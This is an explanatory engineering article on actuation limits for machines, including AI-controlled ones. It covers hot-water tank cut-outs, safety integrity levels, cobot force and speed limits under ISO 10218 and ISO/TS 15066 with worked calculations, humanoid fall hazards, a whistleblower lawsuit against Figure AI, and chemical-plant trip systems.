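# Actuation limits for AI-controlled machines: how they are set, enforced and changed

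## What an actuation limit is and what happens when it is reached

An actuator is the part of a machine that turns a command into a physical effect, such as a motor, valve, heater or brake. An actuation limit is a configured value of force, speed, temperature, travel or dose beyond which the machine may not act on its controller's command alone. Engineers have long put such limits on chemical plants, nuclear reactors, aircraft and household boilers. The computers and networks that run this equipment are called operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, describes OT as systems that detect or cause direct change by monitoring or controlling devices and processes.

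Some companies now let neural networks adjust cooling equipment, and language models can issue commands to robots. Engineers cannot fully predict what such a controller will command, so they have to rely more on limits that hold regardless of the command.

The sealed ("unvented") hot-water tank found in many British buildings, which can explode if it overheats, illustrates nearly all the important parts of an actuation limit.

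### From sensor to actuator

A temperature sensor sits in the water. A controller, which may be a thermostat or a computer, compares the sensor's reading with the setpoint, or target temperature, and switches the heater on or off. The heater warms the water, the reading changes, and the cycle repeats.

Each part of this path can fail. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in its guidance on control systems at major-hazard sites that actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip system. A sensor can also miss a fault if it measures a stand-in for the quantity that matters. HSE gives the example of a stirrer in a chemical reactor. If the blades fall off, the shaft still turns at its usual speed, and only measuring torque will reveal the loss.

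An engineer can limit either the command or the result. A command limit bounds what the controller may order, such as "open the valve no more than 40%". A state limit bounds the measured result, such as "never above 95 °C". If the thermostat on a 200-litre tank with a 3 kW heater sticks on at 60 °C, the water warms by about 13 °C an hour, ignoring heat losses, and reaches 100 °C in a little over three hours. Capping the heater at 40% of its power only delays this to nearly eight hours. A state limit would stop the heating, provided that its sensor reads correctly. The command limit needs no temperature sensor, which is a good reason to have both.

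Limits also differ in what they restrict. The 95 °C ceiling is a limit on size. A rule that the water may warm by no more than 10 °C an hour is a limit on rate, which reduces thermal stress on the vessel and gives people time to notice a mistake. A limit on accumulated effect caps a running total, such as kilowatt-hours of heat, litres of reagent or a patient's radiation dose. Without one, a series of permitted steps can together exceed what is allowed. For example, if a controller may raise the setpoint by 2 °C per command and nothing counts the commands, twenty of them take the tank from 60 °C to 100 °C. A post on IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends similar limits for AI systems that take actions in software, with one cap on the size of a change and another on the number of actions per minute or day, because automation repeats its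 errors.

### Why the values are nested

Engineers usually set more than one limit. The first is an alarm above the normal range, which alerts a person. The next is a trip, an automatic action that brings the equipment to a safe state when a measured value reaches a set point above the alarm. The trip's set point is below the safety limit, the value that the process must never pass.

The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) describes the sequence for hot-water tanks. The thermostat holds the water at around 60 °C. If the thermostat fails, a thermal cut-out must stop the heating before the water is hot enough to open a relief valve. The valve normally opens at no more than 90 °C and lets hot water escape. The stored water must never exceed 100 °C.

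The gaps are there because every response takes time. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), produced by regulators and industry after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, shows how to calculate them for liquid levels. In one of its examples, fuel flows into a tank at up to 1,200 m³ an hour. The safety limit is 19.50 m, the height at which the floating roof inside the tank strikes a stiffening spar. The trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, including time to close another valve if the trip fails. In that time 40 m³ of fuel raises the level by 0.08 m, so the trip is set at 19.42 m. The alarm is set 0.20 m below the trip, which allows another five minutes, and the normal fill level is the same distance below the alarm.

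| | Fuel tank (level) | Hot-water tank (temperature) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | up to 19.02 m | about 60 °C |
| Alarm | 19.22 m | none specified |
| Trip | 19.42 m | cut-out, below the relief valve's setting |
| Relief valve | none in the example | normally 90 °C or less |
| Safety limit | 19.50 m | 100 °C |

Each gap in the fuel-tank figures must be at least the fastest rate of change multiplied by the time needed to respond. The Leadership Group adds allowances for surges in level and for thermal expansion, and a full calculation also covers instrument error, as the nuclear industry's trip settings do. Owners have a reason to keep the gaps small, since they cannot use the storage between the normal level and the alarm, but if that gap is too small, ordinary surges set off false alarms.

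### Four responses at a limit

The mildest response is to reduce the command to the permitted value. If the controller orders 70% power and the limit is 40%, the heater receives 40% and the process continues. The designer must feed this reduction back to the controller. Many industrial controllers add up their past error, and without this feedback they keep accumulating demand for heat, then heat the water past the setpoint.

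A system can instead refuse the command. HSE defines an interlock as a device that prevents an operator or a control system from doing something that might start a hazard, such as switching on the heater in an empty tank. Interlocks reset themselves once the condition clears. Refusing a command leaves the machine doing whatever it was doing before, so it protects people only if that was harmless. For example, if a heater is running at 60% and an interlock blocks a command for 90%, the heater stays at 60% and the water keeps getting hotter.

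The system can also hold the command and refer it to a person. If a named person or body must authorise anything beyond the value, the limit is an approval threshold.

The remaining response is to move to a safe state, a condition in which the process presents no unacceptable hazard. The hot-water tank needs only to have its heat disconnected so that the water cools, which HSE calls passive protection. Other processes need active protection, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that slows a reaction, which works only while the power, water or compressed air it depends on lasts. Switching everything off can be dangerous, because in a reactor that generates its own heat, the loss of stirring alone may cause a runaway reaction. HSE also advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is a good justification for them. Somebody has to reset the hot-water tank's cut-out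 by hand, which gives them a chance to find out why it tripped.

### When the process can wait for a person

The Leadership Group divides an operator's response to an alarm into observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. All four must happen after the alarm and before the process passes the point of no return. The stuck thermostat on the 200-litre tank allows about three hours, enough for somebody to come home and switch off the heater. Fuel tanks allow much less time. One company in the Group's examples, which had no automatic trip, timed its emergency drills and settled on ten minutes for all its tanks, compared with the two minutes claimed for an automatic trip. A robot arm about to strike a hand leaves only a fraction of a second, which is too little time to ask a person.

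The behavior of the process while it waits for a person to answer matters as much as the length of the wait. If a controller requests a rise in the setpoint from 60 °C to 80 °C, the water can stay at 60 °C until somebody answers, so an unanswered request does no harm. If the water has already reached 85 °C and is still warming, it will keep warming when nobody answers, so the alarm needs an automatic trip as a backup.

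People make mistakes even when they have time to respond. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one in every ten times it is needed, and accepts a rate of one in a hundred only where the employer has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Adding more approvals does not solve this, because, as the IET EngX post points out, approvals become routine if every action needs one.

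### Safety functions and their grades

A safety function is a function whose failure would raise the risk of harm. The hot-water cut-out performs one. When nobody has assessed the risk, HSE tells its inspectors to treat an instrumented system as a safety function if they can link its action to preventing serious injury. HSE's *Functional safety* defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on such systems working correctly.

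IEC 61508, the general international standard, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The measure is the average probability of failure on demand for functions that act only occasionally, and dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use. HSE sets the boundary between the two at one demand a year. The bands below for the first measure come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), and those for the second come from Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

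| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Machinery designers often use performance level (PL) instead, a five-step grade that runs from a, the lowest, to e, the highest.

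A SIL applies to the whole path, so engineers add the failure probabilities of the sensor, logic and actuator. In a fuel-tank example from the Leadership Group, the sensor contributes 0.00303, the logic 0.00071 and the valve 0.00003, for a total of about 0.0038, which is within SIL 2. Adding a second sensor and a second valve reduces the total to 0.0011. The sensor accounts for most of the total here, but HSE names the actuator as the usual weak point, so a designer cannot assume the same proportions in another installation. The figures assume a complete test every year; if tests are less frequent, hidden faults go undetected for longer. The Leadership Group does not accept a claim of SIL 2 or higher for a function that includes an operator's response.

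Hardware statistics cover only part of the problem. The IEC (2022), which publishes the standard, separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, such as software errors and wrong specifications, and says SILs exist because systematic failures are important. A badly chosen limit is a systematic failure. For example, a cut-out set to 120 °C could work every time and still let the water boil.

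### Keeping the limiter apart from the controller

The risk reduction in the table holds only if the protection does not fail together with the controller. HSE does not let a plant claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system, which is roughly one in eleven years. At that rate, a tank with a cut-out that fails on one demand in a hundred overheats about once in 1,100 years. But if half of the controller's failures come from a sensor that reads too low, and the cut-out uses the same sensor, the cut-out does nothing in those cases. The tank then overheats about once in 23 years, even though the cut-out is otherwise as reliable as before.

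Shared software creates the same weakness, because identical programs contain identical errors. HSE calls duplicate control processors that monitor each other "extremely vulnerable" to such common failures, and recommends different technology for protective systems that must be independent. A trip also stops being a reliable limit if the controller, or anyone who has broken into it, can rewrite the trip value. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) includes access security among its reasons for keeping control and safety systems apart, and notes that engineers change ordinary control systems far more often than safety systems. For unvented hot-water tanks in England, the UK Government's *Approved Document G* (2024) calls for at least two independent safety devices in addition to any thermostat.

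Another of the Association's reasons for separation is that it reduces the analysis needed, which helps most when the controller is hard to analyse. HSE's older guidance describes the use of a learning system for direct process control as "novel" and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks. An engineer can verify a separate cut-out without understanding the controller. Runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor replaces an untrusted controller's commands when safety is at stake, applies the same idea to aircraft.

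The controller's behaviour still matters when the trip is independent of it. A controller that saves energy by working close to a limit may set off the trip every week, when the designers expected one demand in ten years. At that rate, a real demand soon follows any hidden fault in the trip, and the designers have to judge the trip by its failures per hour. HSE therefore expects even controllers with no safety role to place demands on the protective system no more often than its design assumed.

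### Four questions to ask of any limit

The hot-water tank's upper limit of 100 °C comes from the boiling point of water at atmospheric pressure, which building regulations adopt. Its lower limit of 60 °C comes from advice, repeated in the Scottish handbook, to store water at no less than that temperature to prevent the growth of *Legionella* bacteria.

What enforces it? On this tank a cut-out and a relief valve do, and neither depends on the thermostat.

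When the machine reaches the limit, the heat goes off. If the shut-off fails, hot water runs out through a pipe to a place where people can see it and it cannot scald them.

Who may change a limit depends on the equipment. A householder can turn the thermostat down, but the manufacturer fixes the cut-out's temperature at the factory, according to the official definition reproduced in Designing Buildings' *Non-self-resetting energy cut-out*. Industrial plants have adjustable trips, so they cannot rely on a factory setting. HSE expects their operators to run a management system that prevents unauthorised modifications, catches ill-conceived authorised ones, and verifies after a change that the safety function still works.

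## Collaborative robots: speed and force limits taken from human pain thresholds

Most industrial robots work behind a fence. A collaborative robot, or cobot, can share a workbench with a person, for example by handing over parts for the person to fit. Cobots are usually light arms with rounded edges and sensors that detect contact, but they can still hit somebody. A robot arm has no natural upper limit like the boiling point of water in a hot-water tank, so a standards committee had to decide how hard a machine may strike or squeeze a person. The committee relied largely on experiments in which researchers pressed on volunteers until it hurt.

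ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it. Part 2 covers the finished installation, or cell, which includes the gripper or other tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Part 2 is mainly for the integrator, the company that assembles the cell. In 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with numerical limits for contact between robots and people.

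### Working without a fence

According to *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021), safety measures must either prevent collisions or keep the force and pressure of any collision below the limits for each body part.

Speed and separation monitoring prevents collisions. A laser scanner or camera tracks how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows collisions but keeps the robot slow and weak enough that they do not injure anyone. Another mode, hand guiding, lets the operator steer the arm by hand.

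A robot cell can combine these methods. In *More safety for humans and machines* (2025), an engineer at the sensor manufacturer SICK describes robots that work at full output while nobody is near and switch to a reduced mode only when somebody approaches. Force limits alone would slow the robot all day, even when nobody is near.

### Pain thresholds from volunteers

Much of the data behind the contact limits comes from the University of Mainz in Germany. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. They used algometry, which involves pressing a probe against the skin with increasing force until the person reports that the pressure has become painful. This can happen without a bruise or any other visible injury. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) of Inail, Italy's national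 institute for insurance against workplace accidents, add in *New standards for industrial robots* that the probe had a flat metal face of 1.4 cm² with rounded edges.

The committee also drew on earlier recommendations from Germany's accident insurers, which set force limits at levels that carried a low risk of minor injury. The resulting table gives a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each region of the body.

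Before 2016, robotics researchers often used the energy a body can absorb before irreversible damage instead of pain thresholds. Car-safety research had already produced plenty of data on this. A pain threshold is a more cautious basis for a limit because pressure usually hurts before it injures. Researchers can also measure pain thresholds on living people.

The Mainz data have two weaknesses. All the volunteers were healthy adults, but a workforce includes people with fragile skin or old injuries. The researchers also pressed on the volunteers more slowly than a moving robot would hit them. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for the difference in speed by allowing at least twice as much force and pressure for contacts shorter than half a second as for slow, sustained contact. Zanella and colleagues consider this consistent with the biomechanical evidence, because tissue tolerates short loads better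 than long ones.

Later experiments have tested these values more directly. Zanella and colleagues cite three groups of researchers. One measured force thresholds in controlled impacts, another separated the onset of pain from the most pain that people would tolerate, and a third studied how the size and shape of the contact change what people feel. Zanella and colleagues argue that such results suit moving robots better than the existing table, which they describe as quasi-static and worst-case. If that description is right, better data would lead to looser limits more often than tighter ones. According to the 2016 specification, its values rest on limited experiments and may change, but ISO carried them over unchanged when it revised the robot standard in 2025.

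### Converting a force limit into a speed limit

Much of the impact has already happened by the time a controller detects a collision, so the integrator converts the force limit into a speed limit that applies before the robot touches anybody.

The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the compressed tissue. A robot with effective mass m_r, moving at speed v, hits a body part of mass m_h that is at rest. The tissue compresses until both are moving at the same speed. Momentum does not change, so this shared speed is m_r v / (m_r + m_h). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the difference is:

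½ μ v², where μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass. The missing energy has gone into the tissue. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F² / 2k, and setting the two energies equal gives:

F = v √(μk), or v = F / √(μk)

For a force limit F, v is the highest permitted relative speed between the robot and the person, so the robot's own maximum speed is lower when a hand is moving towards it.

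The specification's derivation assumes that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound.

Suppose a robot with an effective mass of 12 kg hits a person's hand. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a study of robots with touch-sensitive covers, uses 280 N as the specification's limit for brief contact, roughly the weight of a 28 kg load. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give the specification's values for a hand as an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The reduced mass is then 12 × 0.6 / 12.6 = 0.57 kg, and the speed limit is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s.

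Kirschner and colleagues give the back a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 35 N/mm. If the chest has the same mass and a lower stiffness of 25 N/mm, its reduced mass with this robot is 9.2 kg and its speed limit is 0.58 m/s. Using the back's stiffness instead would lower the limit to 0.49 m/s, so an error of that size in the stiffness has a moderate effect.

| Collision | Reduced mass | Force limit | Highest speed |
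|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg robot, free hand | 0.57 kg | 280 N | 1.35 m/s |
| 6 kg robot, free hand | 0.55 kg | 280 N | 1.38 m/s |
| 12 kg robot, chest | 9.2 kg | 280 N | 0.58 m/s |
| 6 kg robot, chest | 5.2 kg | 280 N | 0.78 m/s |

Halving the robot's mass does little to protect a free hand, which is much lighter than almost any robot and gets knocked aside. It does more to protect the chest, which moves away much less easily. An integrator who expects contact with the torso therefore gains more from a light robot arm than one who expects contact only with free hands.

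In the same model, the force on the hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after first contact, and the force on the chest after about 30. A robot that detects the collision and stops can shorten the contact that follows, but it has very little time to reduce the first peak, so the speed limit has to keep that peak low.

Both masses in the formula are approximations. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification counts it as 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. It counts a thigh of about 9.8 kg as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person's leg cannot swing out of the way.

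The specification calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of all its moving parts plus the load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 12 kg. The actual effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the simple rule was often too cautious, which slows production, but did not account for hazardous effects in some postures. Even the simple rule requires data that integrators may not have. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial robots and found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one.

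IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad surfaces such as a padded arm. When pressure is the tighter limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so a gripper that touches the skin over 0.5 cm² may move only half as fast as one that touches it over 1 cm². A larger area stops raising the permitted speed once the total force reaches its own limit. Kirschner and colleagues note that the specification advises against sharp contact in all cases, so slowing down does not make a knife-like tool acceptable.

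### Clamping

A hand clamped between the robot and, for example, a table has a lower force limit than a hand that can move away, because the force can last for seconds or minutes and the person cannot pull free. If the brief-contact limit of 280 N is twice the sustained limit, the sustained limit is 140 N.

Clamping also makes the initial impact harder, because a trapped hand cannot recoil and so behaves as if it had infinite mass. The reduced mass then equals the robot's full 12 kg, and the speed that produces 280 N falls from 1.35 m/s to 0.30 m/s. To stay within 140 N, the robot would have to move at no more than 0.15 m/s. The model predicts that hitting the trapped hand at 1.35 m/s would produce a peak force of about 1,280 N, more than four times the limit for brief contact.

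ISO/TS 15066 accounts for how long the force lasts, but not for the fact that a trapped body part cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend the infinite-mass version of the formula wherever the robot could trap somebody.

Kirschner and colleagues found a related problem in the definitions. The specification first separates the two kinds of contact by whether the person can move away, but later adds how long the force lasts. Most modern cobots back off when they detect a collision, so a robot may pin a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second. The clamping limit seems to apply because the person cannot recoil, but the short contact suggests the higher limit. Guidance from TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company, allows the higher limit in such cases.

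The choice greatly changes the permitted speed. An integrator who treats this event as an ordinary brief contact, with a hand mass of 0.6 kg, gets a limit of 1.35 m/s. One who uses the infinite mass gets 0.30 m/s. One who applies the sustained limit has to measure, because the specification gives no formula, and by the reasoning above would end up near 0.15 m/s. All three could claim to have followed the same document. Kirschner and colleagues think it most realistic to treat the event as a short impact on a body part that cannot move, which gives 0.30 m/s. IBF Solutions describes the 2025 edition as still separating the two kinds of contact by whether the person can get away, so the ambiguity may remain.

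### Keeping the robot at a distance

Speed and separation monitoring avoids the question of pain altogether, provided that the robot comes to rest before the person arrives. The necessary distance is the sum of everything that can move before then, plus allowances for what the sensors may miss:

S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs from when the sensor could detect the person to when braking begins, t_s is the braking time, and d_s is the distance the robot travels while braking. C allows for an arm that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

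Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The robot covers 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking. With 0.20 m for C and Z together, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.09 m away. If the robot moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes equally hard, the distance falls to about 0.5 m.

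In the faster case, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the total. A quicker sensor or better brakes save more space than expected from the robot's speed alone, because they also shorten the time the person keeps walking. The method needs floor space and rules out tasks in which the person and the moving robot handle the same part. It also depends on a sensor detecting the person in time, whereas a speed limit based on contact force still protects someone who hasn't been detected. A separate standard, ISO 13855, covers the use of laser scanners and light curtains for this purpose.

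### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

In February 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts of ISO 10218. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Annex M of Part 2 now contains the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, and SICK notes that the standard also sets out how to measure contact.

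The committee also stopped using the term "collaborative robot". It now uses "collaborative" only for an application, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job. The tool matters because even a slow, low-force arm is dangerous if it carries a sharp blade. Zanella and colleagues explain that the old label had encouraged people to believe that these robots were safe by design and to neglect other precautions.

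Part 1 now divides industrial robots into two classes. A Class I robot must have moving parts that weigh 10 kg or less, a tool that cannot exceed 250 mm/s, and a maximum force of 50 N. These limits must come from how the robot is built, so a software limit on a stronger machine does not count. All other industrial robots are in Class II.

The 50 N figure also comes from the Mainz study. Ferraro and colleagues report that it is below the onset of pain at every site tested. Under the specification's rule, a Class I arm without a load has an effective mass of no more than 5 kg. The contact formula gives a peak force of about 150 N when such an arm first hits a trapped hand at 250 mm/s, well below 280 N.

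The test area is less clear. Ferraro and colleagues found that one part of the final draft required a contact area of at least 0.5 cm² and another required 1 cm², and they asked for clarification. A force of 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm² on the smaller area and 50 N/cm² on the larger.

Because Class I robots can do less harm, their safety functions need only PL b, the second-lowest performance level, which a single channel with no self-monitoring can reach. Under the 2011 edition, every robot needed PL d with a redundant design. The new edition also accepts PL d without that redundancy if the function has fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 258 years of continuous operation.

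The robot's lower grade can limit the grade of the whole safety function. Ferraro and colleagues describe a protective stop that combines a robot stop at PL b with a gripper stop at PL c. If both parts must work and the designer knows only their grades, the designer can rate the combination no higher than PL b. An integrator who fits a hazardous tool to a Class I robot may therefore need to add an external safety function or ask for a robot with a higher grade.

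Part 2 now grades each safety function separately. IBF Solutions lists PL c for the emergency stop, and PL d for both the protective stop and the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer can accept these defaults or justify different grades with a fuller risk assessment.

Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the committee and works for the parent group of the cobot maker Universal Robots, says in the company's *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* that Part 1 now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from only a few in the old edition. She expects every manufacturer to have gaps to close before the old standard is withdrawn in spring 2027. The European Commission listed the new editions in the EU's *Official Journal* on 7 September 2026, so a machine built to them is now presumed to meet the safety requirements of the Machinery Directive.

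### Entering, protecting and testing the limits

The integrator lists the possible contacts and notes, for each one, which part of the body the robot could touch, what would touch it, and whether the person could move away. They look up the force and pressure limits, calculate a speed, and enter it in the robot's safety settings according to the manufacturer's instructions. The robot's motion program runs separately. If the program commands 1 m/s in a zone where the safety setting is 0.58 m/s, the safety function must slow or stop the arm. This applies whether a technician wrote the program or a robot foundation model, a neural network trained to control robots, generates the movements.

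This separation only helps if the program cannot alter the safety settings. iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists the integrity of parameter settings and communications among the subjects of Part 1. A password restricts who can open the settings. The controller also computes a checksum, a short code derived from all the values. If the code on the screen differs from the one in the test report, the settings have changed since the test. Neither measure stops an authorised person from entering a bad value. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent settings changes that could create a hazard.

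The integrator then measures real collisions in the finished cell by letting the robot run into an instrument placed where a person might be hit. A spring and damper inside the instrument imitate the body part, and the instrument records the force over time. Kirschner and colleagues used a commercial device of this kind from the German company Pilz. It compares the first peak in force with the limit for brief contact, and the force that remains afterwards with the limit for sustained contact. These measurements reveal errors that a calculation cannot, such as a wrong robot mass or a slow reaction to contact, but they cover only the places and postures the integrator tested.

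Later changes can make a tested limit wrong even if nobody changes the setting. In the examples above, a new load that raises the robot's effective mass from 12 kg to 15 kg lowers the permitted speed for the chest from 0.58 to 0.54 m/s. A new gripper with half the contact area halves the permitted speed where pressure is the tighter limit. A new program may have a larger effect than either, although the equipment looks the same. If it moves the arm's path close to a fixture, the arm can trap a hand that was previously free to recoil, and the permitted speed drops from 1.35 m/s to 0.30 m/s or less.

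Integrators therefore have to repeat the relevant part of the assessment after a change of tool, load or program. Ferraro and colleagues note that robot manufacturers must give instructions for any tests needed after somebody replaces a part or adds optional hardware or software that can affect safety. According to SICK, a significant change to an existing installation in Europe requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure behind the CE mark.

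Many factories buy an arm and build the cell themselves. Nelson Shea says Part 2 applies to these factories too, though some assume it doesn't, because its requirements cover integration work no matter who does it. In such a factory, the people who want the robot to run faster may also hold the password.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All of this assumes that the robot can stop safely. When a cobot on a fixed base loses power, brakes on its joints hold the arm in place. A two-legged humanoid robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so if a protective stop cuts power to its motors, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

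The contact formula shows how quickly a fall becomes dangerous. A humanoid 1.6 m tall and weighing 60 kg can be treated as a uniform rod that topples about its feet. At a height of 1.3 m, about adult chest height, its effective mass is 30 kg, and the 280 N limit allows a speed of 0.43 m/s. The falling rod passes that speed after leaning only about 6 degrees. At 30 degrees, the same point is moving at about 2 m/s, nearly five times the limit. These figures are rough, because a real humanoid would bend and might catch itself, but a speed limit on its arms would not slow such a fall.

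The safe state for a humanoid may therefore be to stand still with the power on, or to crouch or sit down under control. These are all forms of active protection that depend on the battery, motors and balance software, so balance becomes a safety function. A simple safety controller can override a fixed arm's complicated software by removing the power, but a humanoid needs some of its most complicated software to keep running during an emergency. If a learned controller provides the balance, engineers will find it hard to show how often it fails.

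Separation monitoring is a partial answer because people can stay outside the area where the robot might fall. For the 1.6 m robot, this adds at least 1.6 m to the distance calculated earlier, and more if the robot is walking or carrying something. That distance could work in a warehouse aisle but not in a kitchen.

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of mobility when a robot is on a mobile platform, and it does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). The standard may therefore cover a factory humanoid's arms, but not its walking or falling. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Household humanoids would need other rules.

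On 21 November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

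Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls* reports further allegations. Gruendel says he warned the chief executive and the chief engineer that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* links the skull-fracture claim to tests of the Figure 02 model. Gruendel also says that, in the same month it closed a large funding round, the company "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to two prospective investors. Figure replies that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. He is seeking damages and a jury trial.

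Even if the court accepts the claim about force, that alone would not show that the robot was unsafe to use. Many industrial arms are strong enough to kill, and factories manage the danger with fences, speed limits and separation from workers. The claim about the safety plan matters more for how limits are governed, because it concerns whether managers can weaken protective measures over the objections of the person responsible for them. Figure also wants to sell robots for homes, where ISO 10218 does not apply and no integrator would measure contact forces. News coverage up to early October 2026 shows no ruling or settlement.

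## Chemical plants: automatic trips kept separate from process control

A chemical plant controls its process with one system and puts its automatic trips in another, called a safety instrumented system. A trip closes a valve or stops a pump regardless of what the control system commands.

The standard for these systems is IEC 61511, which applies the general rules of IEC 61508 to process plants. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition, amended in 2017, as the current one. The standard requires a more reliable trip behind a controller that fails more often, so engineers can calculate how much extra protection a process needs if a less predictable controller takes over.

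### Sensors, logic and valves

A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic solver and final elements. The logic solver is the computer or relay circuit that determines whether to trip, and the final elements are the valves or pumps that carry out the trip. For example, when a sensor near the top of a fuel tank detects that the level is too high, the logic solver cuts the power that holds the inlet valve open. The valve closes when it loses power, so a power failure also stops the flow.

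Like the hot-water tank's cut-out, the trip must not depend on parts that can fail with the controller, so it has its own sensors and valves. The Process Safety Leadership Group, in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, also prefers continuous level sensors to on-off switches. The trip system can compare a continuous reading with the control system's gauge and raise an alarm if the two disagree. An on-off switch usually gives the same signal when it is broken as when the level is low.

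### Voting between sensors

A sensor can fail to detect a real danger, or it can trip the plant when there is none. Adding sensors reduces one or both problems, depending on how many must agree before the plant trips.

Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of being broken when the plant needs it, and each gives a false reading once every ten years. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either sensor can trip the plant. The trip fails only if both are broken, but a false reading from either one causes a false trip. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, two sensors must agree, so one faulty sensor can neither block a real trip nor cause a false one.

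| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | The same, if 5% of faults hit every sensor | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | one in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | 1 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | one in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 3 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 | very rare |

False trips affect safety as well as production. Each one makes the plant shut down and restart, and operators who see many of them have a reason to switch the trip off.

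The middle column shows why adding sensors eventually stops helping. If a technician calibrates all the sensors with the same faulty instrument, they will all give wrong readings. Even when such shared faults make up only 5% of all faults, they account for most of the remaining risk in both redundant arrangements. Replacing one sensor with a different type would then reduce the risk more than adding another of the same type.

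### Proof tests

A trip may go years without operating, so a fault in it can stay hidden until the plant needs the trip. Technicians look for such faults with proof tests, in which they trigger the trip on purpose.

If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and technicians test the trip at intervals of T, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 on average. The probability that the trip is broken at a random moment is therefore roughly λT/2. For a trip that averages one hidden fault every 200 years, this probability is 0.0025 with yearly tests and 0.005 with tests every two years.

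The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. The Leadership Group wants the test to cover the whole path where practicable, from real liquid touching the sensor to the valve closing. It also asks for a test before maintenance, to show whether the trip would have worked during the preceding months, and another afterwards, to show whether the technician left it working.

### Process safety time

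Process safety time is the time between a fault and the harm it would cause if no protection acted. According to Control Global's *IEC 61511 second edition updates*, the 2016 edition defined the term and requires plants to document that each trip responds in less than that time.

Suppose a tank has room for another 275 m³ of fuel when its inlet valve sticks open. The tank overflows in 30 minutes at a flow of 550 m³ an hour, and in 18 minutes at 900 m³ an hour. The trip has much less time to act, because the level must first rise to the trip value. If the trip acts when there is room for only 30 m³, it has 3.3 minutes at the lower flow and 2 minutes at the higher one. A valve that takes 2.5 minutes to close would therefore prevent an overflow only at the lower flow. A controller can shorten the process safety time by raising the flow, without changing the trip value.

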